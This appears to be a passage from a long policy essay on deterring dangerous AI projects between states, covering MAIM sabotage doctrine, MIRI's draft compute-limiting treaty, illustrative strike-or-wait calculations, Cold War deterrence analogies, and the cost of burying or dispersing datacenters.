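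The yearly lists would settle which sites the pledge covered, and they would be easy to copy because satellites can already find most frontier datacenters. But a state cannot both declare a site and conceal it, so such a pledge would conflict with part of Mazarr's plan. A list of protected places would also be useful to an attacker. After the Gulf strikes, Iranian news agencies listed dozens of technology sites in the region as suitable targets, including American companies' datacenters.

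### The likely reply from MAIM's authors

Hendrycks and colleagues would probably object that hardening and a no-attack pledge together would protect the project that most needs stopping. Suppose a government has promised not to attack and then learns that its rival has begun an intelligence recursion in a buried datacenter. The rival could go on to dominate or could lose control of the system. The pledge would rule out sabotage when sabotage might still prevent either outcome, and hardening would make sabotage more difficult if the government broke the pledge.

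Mazarr's forecast of gradual progress does more to ease the fear of dominance than the fear of losing control of AI. His resilience program includes work on keeping AI under control, better cybersecurity, and protection for critical infrastructure. But only the developer can take the most important precautions, and under his plan a worried rival could only ask it to do so. Sabotage would not need the developer's consent, though it would be crude and might fail.

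Negotiators could try to meet the objection with an exception that ends the pledge if a state begins fully automated AI research. Each government would then have to judge when its rival had crossed that line, and the lack of a recognizable line was one of the first objections to MAIM in the RAND critique. India and Pakistan avoided this problem because their promise depends on the kind of plant at a given location, regardless of how far its work has advanced.

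## The case for limiting AI computing power by treaty

A third group of strategists would regulate the number of chips in a datacenter rather than how heavily it is fortified. The main advocates of this approach are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They think superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction, and they want states to prevent its development by treaty. Part of their case is a criticism of MAIM that would apply even if no datacenter were hardened.

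### Seven conditions for deterrence

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawing partly on earlier work by Mazarr:

- A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
- Its rivals can monitor the red line.
- They can communicate the red line clearly.
- They are credibly able to carry out their threat.
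- They are credibly willing to do so.
- The threatened cost outweighs what the state would gain.
- The state's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

Abecassis thinks MAIM's biggest problem is its red line. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at an intelligence recursion, but a rival that waited that long would have almost no margin for error. A line based on a model's abilities could come earlier but would be hard for a foreign government to monitor from outside. Even developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and a finished model can gain new abilities from further training or from the software around it.

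Abecassis also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they can often notice tampering and return to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games he describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides slowed down but kept going. He acknowledges that the sample is small. The games are also weak evidence because their designers largely decide how well sabotage works.

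If sabotage only delays an AI project, the threat of it may not deter a government that hopes for lasting dominance or fears that its rival will achieve it. Rivals might then have to threaten assets unrelated to AI, which would replace deterrence by denial with a more dangerous deterrence by punishment. Abecassis is less certain about the conditions that depend on leaders' psychology. An escalation ladder could help a government demonstrate its resolve, and cautious leaders might abandon a project that would probably fail. But fear of losing the race could make leaders reckless.

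A norm against hardening would help with only one of the seven conditions, the ability to carry out the threat. It would keep a datacenter vulnerable to attack, but rivals would still not know when to attack, and the developer could still resume work elsewhere from a saved copy.

### Threats that could themselves be deterred

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, lacks an unmistakable red line, a clear view of the danger, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. Identifying the attacker matters less under MAIM because it does not depend on retaliation, but a state still has to detect a dangerous project before stopping it.

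A more serious objection is that the victim could deter the sabotage. A 2018 American nuclear policy review left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Governments also regard training an AI as normal and a missile strike on a datacenter as outrageous. MAIM would require them to treat some training runs or large datacenters as acts of war.

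Wildeford and Delaney write that the United States could seek a treaty with China, with better verification and perhaps deliberately vulnerable AI projects, or it could reject MAIM by promising massive retaliation, hardening its datacenters and hiding its progress. They call the second option risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines. In the comments below their article, a defender of MAIM calls the threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening." A norm that covered only concrete and air defenses would still let states protect their datacenters by threatening retaliation.

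### Moving the red line to chips

Abecassis would draw red lines much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters. States would then try to prevent the most advanced AI projects from starting. This would also delay some of AI's benefits.

AI chips are easier to monitor than a model's abilities because few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to produce them. Production is becoming less concentrated as China's domestic industry grows.

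An earlier red line would also make imperfect sabotage more useful. Setting a project back by a year achieves little if the developer is weeks from superintelligence and can try again. If the developer still has to make the chips and build the datacenter, its rivals may have years to notice, negotiate and act again. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use "breakout time" to mean the time a state would need to secretly exceed permitted AI capabilities. They suggest lengthening it by dismantling datacenters and chip factories, much as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. They also point out that states might run out of ways to sabotage each other as their defenses improve.

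However, a limit on chips becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, work that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 40 in five years. They think intelligence agencies can probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips but may find it quite hard to locate one of fewer than 100. They would therefore also restrict research on more efficient training and better chips, which would make the treaty far more intrusive than a rule about buildings.

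### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would put the United States and China in charge as the first members of an Executive Council. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps that chips perform) and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, which is above the proposed limit.

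Sixteen H100 chips would take about two years to reach the upper limit, while Colossus 2, at the same efficiency, would take about 11 minutes. A state that kept its largest datacenters could therefore break the limit almost at once, although reaching superintelligence would presumably take much longer. This is why the draft relies heavily on monitoring inside the sites.

**Where states may keep chips.** Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site. States would have 120 days to gather and register these clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. The largest datacenters could stay where they are, under private ownership, while owners of smaller clusters would move their chips to monitored sites and use them remotely. Hendrycks wants large datacenters far from cities, but Scher and colleagues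 do not require this because they expect states could usually shut one down without much harm to its neighbors.

Before a training run in the monitored range could begin, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve it in writing. Declared sites would be under continuous monitoring, which could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. Foreign inspectors might have less access to military sites. If the Council called for an inspection of a suspected secret site, the host country would have to open it within 24 hours. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence and on what it inferred from the veto.

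If inspectors could not confirm that chips were doing permitted work, the owner would have to switch them off and let inspectors check that they stayed off. The draft also allows for chips that the Council can disable remotely. Scher and colleagues thought it would take two to five years to make such controls secure against a capable state. In their notes, they suggest two further options that would make it harder to leave the agreement. The United States and China could install switches that let each disable the other's chips, or chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. The switches would be a version of the joint off-switch that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, except that they would disable the chips permanently.

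As a last resort, members could use "Protective Actions," from hacking to military strikes on AI hardware. They would agree in advance not to retaliate against a justified action. The draft would also allow attacks on states outside the agreement, which would have made no such promise. It justifies these attacks as self-defense, stretching the UN Charter much as Hendrycks and Khoja do.

The draft mainly controls training because, in August 2025, its authors did not think that running existing models would greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that more capable models would also require controls on use, which would be more invasive. Leading laboratories now rely on AI for a growing share of their research, so a treaty negotiated today would probably need those controls.

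### What would become of a non-hardening norm

The draft has no clause on burial, fortification or air defense. It does restrict some of the other measures that count as hardening:

| Form of hardening | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Burial | None, but inspectors must have access |
| Dispersal | States may not use so many sites that monitoring becomes infeasible |
| Concealment | States may not deliberately hide activity from satellites and other remote monitoring |
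| Active defense | None |
| Redundancy | Spare chips count as working chips, but there is no rule on backup power or cooling |

A state could therefore put a declared datacenter in a bunker and still comply. This seems to be a gap, because Scher and colleagues want to concentrate chips partly so that other states can "surveil and disable" them. Inspectors could still monitor a datacenter in a bunker, but it would be much harder to destroy if the owner expelled them and resumed training. A ban on putting datacenters in bunkers or on submarines might close the gap. Barnett and Scher had mentioned such a ban six months earlier, but only as an example in a list of research questions.

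Whether a treaty needs a non-hardening clause depends on how states would enforce it. If force is the last resort, a ban on burying datacenters keeps that option open. If chips stop working without regular approval from other countries, depth matters much less, although a bunker would give its owner time and privacy to remove the controls. A treaty that destroyed most AI chips would leave little worth fortifying. Scher and colleagues decided against this to preserve the benefits of existing AI, even though a state might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry. Their plan keeps the chips, and secure remote controls might take years to develop, so a non-hardening clause would be useful at least until those controls are ready.

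A government might also find the clause easier to accept as part of a treaty than on its own. The draft allows attacks only in response to dangerous AI work, so a site that followed the rules would have some protection. That protection would be weaker against the two leading powers, since either could veto a finding that it had attacked without good reason.

### Whether enforcement has to come first

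Hendrycks and colleagues argued against a voluntary moratorium in March 2025. They said that armed forces want the same dangerous capabilities that would trigger a pause, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," they wrote. Hendrycks and Khoja later wrote that wary rivals would probably not accept a halt without a way to "detect and deny violations." They expect the threat of sabotage to push states toward transparency, which could support earlier red lines and an enforceable agreement.

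MIRI's draft, which appeared after both arguments, answers much of the objection because it provides for inspections and, if necessary, force. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether states must establish deterrence before they can negotiate a treaty.

Abecassis calls the MAIM argument circular where it claims that threats of sabotage give states the leverage to demand inspections. If a state threatens to act when its rival starts a recursion but cannot detect one without inspections, it needs the inspections before the threat can work. The criticism is fair if the threat depends on a recursion, but a state could start by relying on spies, or by threatening sabotage if its rival refuses to admit inspectors, since a refusal is easy to observe. Spies may learn too little, though, and punishing a refusal could mean attacking a harmless datacenter. Abecassis considers these broader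 threats unprecedented and expects states to resist them as blackmail.

Fortification could also serve as a trigger that avoids the circularity, because a state can describe it in advance and its rivals have some chance of seeing the construction. But it fails Abecassis's first condition, since a developer could run a recursion in an ordinary, unfortified datacenter without activating the trigger.

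Other researchers question whether a treaty needs strong enforcement. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if leaders understood how dangerous a race would be for everyone, their fear of starting one might be enough. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine this idea with a model in which two states each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If leaders think losing control of AI would be bad enough relative to the benefits of winning, each state prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they are somewhat less worried, each may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will race. If they are less worried still, and the two states are closely matched, both race.

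Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is therefore wrong if leaders are worried enough, but Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are currently limited. In the middle case, states need assurance that their rivals have paused, and inspections might provide it without anyone first threatening sabotage. Scher and colleagues outline a gradual route in which the United States and China would set up secure communication channels and exchange confidential information on datacenter locations and capacities before agreeing to any limits. Each would learn about the other's datacenters in return for disclosing its own, which avoids the circularity, but both would have to want the exchange. When the draft appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still saw no political will for the full agreement.

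## Whether exposure makes an attack more or less likely

Hendrycks and colleagues expect attacks on exposed datacenters to be rare, because states would not start projects that their rivals could easily stop. Their critics at RAND expect exposure to make attacks more likely. Either prediction could come true, depending on what a rival can learn about a project and whether it learns this while the site is still vulnerable.

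### A worked example

Suppose a state is watching a rival's AI project and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it is dangerous. If a dangerous project finishes, the watching state loses 100. Striking the datacenter costs it 35, mostly through retaliation, and it pays this even if the project was harmless. A strike succeeds with probability 0.8 on an exposed site and 0.3 on a hardened one. These numbers are illustrative. The watcher picks the option with the lower expected cost:

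| Situation | Strike now | Wait or hold back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site stays exposed, and the watcher will learn the truth later | 35 + (0.5 × 0.2 × 100) = 45 | 0.5 × (35 + 0.2 × 100) = 27.5 | Wait |
| The owner will harden the site before the watcher learns the truth | 35 + (0.5 × 0.2 × 100) = 45 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | Strike now |
| The site is already hardened | 35 + (0.5 × 0.7 × 100) = 70 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | Hold back |
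| The site is exposed, but the watcher will never learn the truth | 35 + (0.5 × 0.2 × 100) = 45 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | Strike now |

A watcher that will learn the truth while the site is still exposed can wait and strike only if the project is dangerous. Half the time the project is harmless and the watcher loses nothing, but otherwise it loses 35 by striking and still has a 20 percent chance of losing another 100. Once the site is hardened, learning the truth no longer helps, because striking a project known to be dangerous would bring an expected loss of 35 + (0.7 × 100) = 105, which is worse than doing nothing.

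Exposure therefore makes an attack less likely only if the watcher can learn in time whether the project is harmless. Waiting lets the watcher avoid striking a harmless project, but the watcher loses this advantage if it finds out too late or never does. A finished bunker is safe from attack in this example. The most dangerous period is while the owner is building defenses, because the watcher can still get through but soon will not be able to.

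In practice a watcher would be unsure whether it will learn in time. Its expected loss from waiting is 27.5 if it does and 50 if it does not, so it strikes at once only if it thinks the chance of learning too late is above 78 percent. A more suspicious watcher might think there is a 70 percent chance of danger. Its expected loss is then 49 from striking, compared with 38.5 from waiting if it learns in time and 70 if it does not, so it strikes if it thinks the chance of learning too late is above 33 percent. The same rumor of tunneling could therefore lead one government to attack but not another.

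### How the builder responds

So far the example has treated the builder's plans as fixed. If they are fixed, exposure makes an attack more likely, because the watcher strikes an exposed site whenever it discovers a dangerous project and never strikes a hardened one. The case for exposure is that it would change the builder's plans.

Suppose a dangerous project costs the builder 30 to attempt and is worth 100 if it succeeds. At an exposed site, there is a four-in-five chance that a watcher learns of the project in time and attacks to stop it. The expected return is only 0.2 × 100 = 20, less than the cost of 30, so the builder does not try and the watcher has nothing to attack. If the project is in a finished bunker, the watcher does not attack and the builder collects the full 100, so the builder goes ahead unless the bunker costs more than 70. Hardening prevents the attack but lets the dangerous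 project finish. People could accept this calculation and still disagree about policy, depending on whether they fear a war or the project more.

If success is worth more than 150, however, the attempt is worthwhile even at an exposed site, and exposure then leads to the attack it was meant to prevent.

A watcher that cannot tell dangerous projects from harmless ones leaves everyone worse off. If all builders kept to harmless work, the watcher would have no reason to strike, so a builder could start a dangerous project without fear of attack. If many builders then did so, the watcher would strike sites it merely suspected, including harmless ones. Each side would exploit any policy the other settled on.

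A builder that hardens a datacenter openly risks a strike during construction. It gains from hardening only if it can work secretly or quickly, or if it believes the watcher is bluffing about a strike. A dangerous builder therefore has a strong reason to hide the work, while a harmless one has a reason to explain it.

Real projects also have more than one decision-maker. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* studies whether China would try to disable an American superintelligence project. It treats each country as a single actor but notes that this fits China better than the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions. An American company might add defenses to protect its investment, and China might mistake them for government policy.

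### What a watcher can learn in time

In a 2025 AI Frontiers article, Jason Ross Arnold gives several reasons to doubt that a watcher would learn the truth soon enough. Chips, computing power and datacenters are the easiest things to observe, but progress also depends on better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, which satellites can't detect. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which cost much less to build than American frontier models. Its release surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

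DeepSeek-R1 is evidence that outsiders can misjudge a laboratory's progress, but it did not give China a decisive lead. A project that needed far more computing power would be easier to notice, but Arnold expects the most important advances to come in bursts. A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before a rival's analysts recognize it.

Arnold also thinks there would be too much to watch. He counted at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models in 2025, some spread over several sites. He thinks Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate, although many publish their models openly. A spy who can see how far a project has advanced can often steal its methods too. States would therefore try to keep spies out even if they had nothing dangerous to hide, and might spread false information to make their own progress look slower.

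A rule against fortification would preserve the watcher's 80 percent chance of a successful strike but solve none of this. Exposure would calm rivals only if they also had inspections, good intelligence or another way to learn what a site was doing.

Intelligence can also be wrong. Arnold imagines Washington seeing China stockpile chips and concluding that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud-computing service. The opposite mistake would be to miss a new model design that put China in the lead. To add such errors to the example, suppose the watcher's eventual report is right 80 percent of the time, whether the project is dangerous or harmless. If the watcher waits and strikes only on a report of danger, its expected cost has three parts:

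- It strikes a dangerous project: 0.4 × 55 = 22.
- It misses a dangerous project: 0.1 × 100 = 10.
- It strikes a harmless project: 0.1 × 35 = 3.5.

The total is 35.5, still well below the 45 for an immediate strike. Waiting would be better even if the report were right only 60 percent of the time, which would give a total of 43.5. In this example, then, fairly poor intelligence is enough to prevent a hasty strike if it arrives in time. But the owner of a harmless datacenter still faces a one-in-five chance of an attack by mistake, and so has a legitimate reason to want either protection or a way to prove that the site is harmless.

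Proving innocence may be easier than catching a cheat. Thomas Schelling, an economist who did much to shape nuclear strategy, discussed a crisis in which each superpower fears that the other is about to attack (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960). He pointed out that radar might miss a bomber trying to sneak past it but could easily confirm the position of one that flew in front of it on purpose. In such a crisis, both governments might badly want to be seen. He advised building more inspection capacity than an agreement needed in normal times, since there would be no time to add it once a crisis began. For AI, this could mean agreeing in advance on how a suspected builder could show outsiders its work within hours.

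### The danger during construction

In the example, the watcher has reason to attack if it expects a site to become nearly invulnerable, but not over every new fence or generator. Suppose the new defenses would lower a strike's chance of success from 80 percent to 60. The expected loss from waiting would then be 0.5 × (35 + 0.4 × 100) = 37.5, still less than the 45 from striking now. The watcher has a reason to strike early only if the defenses would push the chance of success below 45 percent. This supports a norm with a fairly generous threshold, which would let owners protect datacenters against drones and terrorists but not bury them.

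A rival has to judge the finished defenses from the early stages of the work, which is difficult because a shallow excavation might be for a cooling reservoir or for the entrance to a deep tunnel. Burial takes years, so the rival could hold off at first and try to find out more, but the pressure to act would increase as the work neared completion. Air defenses can arrive in days, which leaves the rival less time to strike but also less time to find out what they are for.

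There are historical cases on both sides. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 before it began operating, partly because a later attack could have spread radioactive material. France did not go to war to stop Germany from fortifying its western border in the late 1930s, even though the forts would make it harder for France to help its allies in the east. Winston Churchill later recounted that Germany's foreign minister had predicted this effect in 1936, saying that central European countries would rethink their foreign policies once they saw that France could not enter German territory.

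The expected losses from fighting help explain the difference. Iraq could do little to retaliate against Israel, while French leaders feared another war like that of 1914. China and the United States are closer to the French case, since each could destroy the other's cities. The result in the example is also sensitive to the numbers. If the watcher stood to lose more than 40 from a strike, instead of 35, it would let the construction go ahead. If it stood to lose more than 80, it would not attack an exposed site even if it knew for certain that the project was dangerous, so exposure would neither provoke attacks nor deter projects.

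### A missile silo or a city

Many Cold War strategists thought that protecting missiles made war less likely but protecting cities made it more likely. Whether a datacenter is more like a missile or a city in this respect depends on their reasons.

The case for protecting weapons was first made about bombers. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter argued that a force deters an attack only if it can survive one, and the vulnerability of American bombers was one of his central concerns. In December 1961 Morton Halperin, then an instructor at Harvard, told a student group that the superpowers still relied mainly on aircraft, which were vulnerable until they left the ground. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Necessity of First Strike Increases Threat* (1961), he thought the most realistic way to reduce the danger of nuclear war was to remove the incentive to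 strike first.

Halperin and Schelling's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) started from the premise that the superpowers were "to some extent trapped by our military technology" (quoted in Francis Gavin, *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, 2026). If each side's weapons are vulnerable, each may strike merely because it expects the other to. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examined how such fears can multiply as each side comes to fear the other's fear. Putting missiles in silos or submarines removes much of the reason to strike quickly.

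For cities, the argument is that exposure makes an attack less likely. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), a reprint of a 1960 essay, compares the standoff between two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages. A state that could shield its population would take back its own hostages while still holding the other side's. A shield over a city could therefore look like preparation for an attack, an odd result of what the political scientist Robert Jervis and others called the "nuclear revolution" in world politics. Schelling suspected that the American government disliked civil defense partly because it might start a new arms race.

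A datacenter resembles a city in one way and a missile silo in another. Like a country that has lost a city, its owner could usually still retaliate after losing it. But if it houses a dangerous project, destroying it also removes something the attacker fears, as destroying a silo does. The closest comparison is probably an unfinished weapons plant, such as Osirak. Mazarr's claim that MAIM inverts nuclear deterrence accounts for only the temptation to strike first.

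The owner's ability to hit back limits the reciprocal fear that Schelling studied. Suppose each power also worries that the other will strike its datacenters, causing a loss of 60. If striking first would prevent this, as it might with parked bombers, the watcher in the example would strike once it put the chance of a rival strike above 29 percent. Its rival could reason the same way, and each would have grounds to raise its estimate. If the rival could strike just as well after being hit, the watcher would face the same possible loss whether it struck or waited, so that loss would give it no reason to hurry.

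Arnold describes a similar spiral for AI, in which each state attacks because it expects to be attacked once it seems close to superintelligence. The spiral is weaker than the nuclear one unless armed forces run their cyber operations or air defenses from the threatened datacenters, because destroying the datacenters would then partly disarm their owner. Separating military computing from frontier training would therefore help keep the peace as well as spare civilians.

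The Cold War doctrine is disputed. A 1963 Hudson Institute report, excerpted in *From the Archive* (2023), proposed that strong defenses could make arms control easier, because a well-protected state could more safely trust limits on offensive weapons. The AI equivalent would be a state that accepts limits because its industry could survive a rival's cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2022), an American defense think tank, objects that the usual case for mutual vulnerability assumes all rational leaders will be very cautious. Gavin adds that the United States never pursued only stability. It also tried to coerce its rivals with nuclear threats, so the absence of nuclear war is not clear evidence that mutual vulnerability works.

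Schelling warned that judgments about which technologies are stabilizing go out of date quickly. A satellite that gives warning of an attack one year might help an attacker choose targets the next. A datacenter could change its role faster by running different software.

### When only missiles are left

A separate danger is that hardening datacenters against hackers and saboteurs could leave rivals with missiles as their only means of attack. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that this could happen partly because well-funded projects can use AI to find and fix their own security flaws. They imagine a state firing at a datacenter because it wrongly believes that a rival is training its most advanced AI there, perhaps after the rival has started to hide its work. The strike could lead to nuclear escalation.

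They add that this could happen even if only one worried state lacked a quieter option. Hacking may also be a weaker option than MAIM's supporters hope, since cyberattacks have rarely done severe, well-targeted damage, even in wars between capable states. Barnett and Scher suggest that governments may also be too slow to develop the sabotage methods they would need.

In the example, losing the quieter options would make attacks rarer but more violent. Suppose a missile strike means a loss of 70 for the watcher, and no option with a smaller loss would work. At a 50 percent chance of danger, the watcher's expected loss is 70 + 10 = 80 if it strikes an exposed site and 50 if it doesn't, so it holds back. If it becomes certain of the danger, the loss is 70 + 20 = 90 if it strikes and 100 if it doesn't, so it strikes. Blocking sabotage would thus prevent attacks based on suspicion alone, but a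 government that was certain and wrong would make a much worse mistake by launching missiles.

The consequences of a missile strike depend on how the victim interprets it. Schelling argued that if both sides' nuclear forces were safe from a first strike, neither would so easily mistake a limited blow for the start of an all-out war, though he acknowledged that a limited exchange could still grow into total destruction. Secure nuclear forces might therefore make a threat against a datacenter more believable, but also more tempting to carry out.

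One of Schelling's own proposals shows the risk. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, he advised President Kennedy that any use of nuclear weapons should aim primarily to send a message about risk and resolve, and only secondarily to destroy targets. Paul Nitze, a senior defense official, later objected that the other side would answer three weapons with six, and that eventually someone would decide to strike first in earnest. Gavin, who recounts the exchange, finds little in the proposal that was stabilizing. A conventional strike on a datacenter would be far less destructive, and its purpose would be easier to understand. But an officer watching a missile might not know whether it was heading for a datacenter or a command post.

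### Models and studies of preventive attack

Several formal models of the race to AGI concern racing rather than attacking. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses "preemption" to mean deploying AGI before a rival does. If the AGI escapes control, both states suffer the same catastrophe. The state that deploys first expects a large prize and the state that waits expects almost none, but both face the same risk. The risk therefore cancels out when a state compares the two choices, and a larger catastrophe does not make waiting more attractive. The paper finds that what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions under which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it, grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

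The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two states decide whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation. Fear of catastrophe may therefore be more useful for preventing a race than for stopping one that has already started.

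Reliable sabotage would change Tan's result, because a state that fell behind could stop the leader instead of accepting defeat. It would have less need to race, and the leader would have less to gain by winning. But Tan also finds that when states verify each other's research, the race slows during development but can become unstable at the final "breakout" stage. A state may have a reason to rush if it learns that a rival's project is nearly finished, even though learning that the project is harmless would give it a reason to wait. Tan suggests that an agreement to share the winner's gains would reduce this danger.

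Political scientists have studied military attack more directly and mostly think it unlikely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also doubt that cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's program, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. They think the risk would rise sharply if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again to avoid permanent domination.

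This complicates the lesson about learning in time. Uncertainty might make the watcher in the example strike early, but according to Rendall and colleagues, it often leads governments to do nothing. If so, clear evidence of a dangerous project would make an attack more likely than ignorance would. Deterrence under MAIM should work this way, provided the builder expects to be found out and stops first, but if the builder carries on, better intelligence leads to war.

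Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three scenarios and judge war unlikely. They find preventive war more likely when a state already has AGI and wants to keep its monopoly than when it is trying to stop a rival from getting AGI first. MAIM is mainly about the second case, in which states that are behind threaten the leader. In the first case, the leader would attack the states that were catching up, and a norm against hardening would leave their datacenters exposed. Weaker states might therefore have more reason to refuse the norm, even though MAIM presents exposure as their protection against stronger ones.

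## Whether large datacenters can be hardened, and who has begun

The danger of a preventive strike depends partly on how well and how quickly an owner could protect a datacenter. Hendrycks and colleagues think burial is too slow and expensive to be practical. They write that building a datacenter deep underground can take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and that total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars. They cite no source for these figures and don't say how large a datacenter they have in mind.

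### What burial would cost

An ordinary site costs $44 billion per gigawatt, about $30 billion of which pays for computing hardware. Only the other $14 billion, for buildings, power and cooling, should rise much if the site goes underground. If that part rose fivefold, a gigawatt would cost 30 + (5 × 14) = $100 billion. At that rate, $300 billion would buy three gigawatts, far more than any AI datacenter has today. The estimate is therefore plausible for a very large site, but much of the money would go on chips that the owner would have bought anyway. The same computers above ground would cost $132 billion. The extra $168 billion is an enormous sum, though a government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might pay it.

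Time looks like the bigger obstacle. The New Carlisle campus took 32 months to get from land clearing to a gigawatt of computing power, so a buried site of about that size would take eight to 13 years if construction took three to five times as long. Even at the pace of Colossus 2, it would take roughly four to seven years, too long to protect a developer that expected to reach superintelligence in three years.

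The owner would also have to guess how much space to dig. The computing capacity of the leading site has grown nearly 15-fold since mid-2024. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the owner of an undersized cavern could make up some of the missing capacity by replacing the old chips. But Hendrycks and colleagues think fitting ten times as many chips into a finished underground site would be prohibitively difficult.

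### Existing underground datacenters

Companies have run datacenters underground for years, mostly in existing spaces. The Swedish company Bahnhof has one under about 30 meters of granite in Stockholm, in a former civil defense bunker, with around 1.5 megawatts of cooling. Iron Mountain, an American storage company, has one about 67 meters down in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania. The Lefdal datacenter in Norway occupies an old mine beside a fjord, uses cold seawater for cooling, and has plans for about 200 megawatts. The computing hardware at Colossus 2 needs six times that, so these sites don't show that burial would work at the scale of a frontier datacenter.

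The computers themselves for a one-gigawatt datacenter would fit in a large mine. A modern rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, so fewer than 10,000 racks would use a gigawatt. At three square meters each, including the aisles, they would cover about 30,000 square meters, or four soccer fields.

Removing the heat is much harder, because nearly all the electricity that enters a datacenter turns into heat. The surrounding rock could not absorb it for long. A gigawatt would warm about 0.7 cubic kilometers of granite by 20 degrees Celsius every year, even if the heat could spread that far. Water that warmed by 10 degrees Celsius on its way through could carry the heat away, but it would have to flow at about 24 cubic meters per second, roughly a third of the average flow of the Thames. Cooling towers use much less water because evaporation removes more heat per liter, but they have to stand in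 the open.

Power is a similar problem. A site of this size needs high-voltage lines or its own power station, and underground generators need air and a way to vent exhaust. An attacker could therefore stop the computers without reaching them. Burial would still help the owner, because chips account for about two-thirds of the cost and are often scarce. An owner that lost only pumps and transformers could resume work sooner than one that lost its chips, especially if it kept spares.

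How well a site is protected also depends on its depth. The largest American conventional bunker-busting bomb can reportedly penetrate about 60 meters of earth, but less hard rock. The Stockholm and Pennsylvania sites may be within its reach, but a mine under several hundred meters of mountain would not be. An aircraft has to carry such a bomb close to its target, which would be very difficult over the United States or China. Even a fairly shallow bunker might therefore usefully protect a superpower's datacenter from another superpower's conventional weapons.

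### Why dispersal may be cheaper

Splitting a project among ordinary buildings avoids most of these costs. The owner needs about the same number of chips and can build at normal speed. It pays for more fiber-optic cable, staff and grid connections, but may get electricity sooner. *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, calls limited power the most significant constraint on datacenter construction and reports that about 60 percent of the capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026. Several 200-megawatt sites may be easier to connect to the grid than one gigawatt site.

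The main technical drawback of splitting training across sites is that it is slower. Chips that train a model together have to combine their updates, usually after every step. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and a link that carries 10 terabits per second would need 1.6 seconds to send it. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the chips wait for each exchange, the project loses about 14 percent of its time. If the sites combine their results only once every 100 steps, the loss is below 0.2 percent, but their copies of the model diverge in the meantime, and each step may improve the model less. Distance matters little, since a signal crosses 1,000 kilometers of fiber in about five milliseconds.

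Developers already spread some training across sites. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several datacenters in 2023. But Epoch AI expected single-site training to remain usual until about late 2027, so dispersal is probably still a handicap, though not a prohibitive one.

Running a finished model at many sites is easier, because its copies can work independently. In an intelligence recursion, thousands of copies of an AI researcher might work at once and could do much of their work from dozens of buildings. They would still need to train each new generation of models, but dispersal might slow such a project less than it slows an ordinary large training run.

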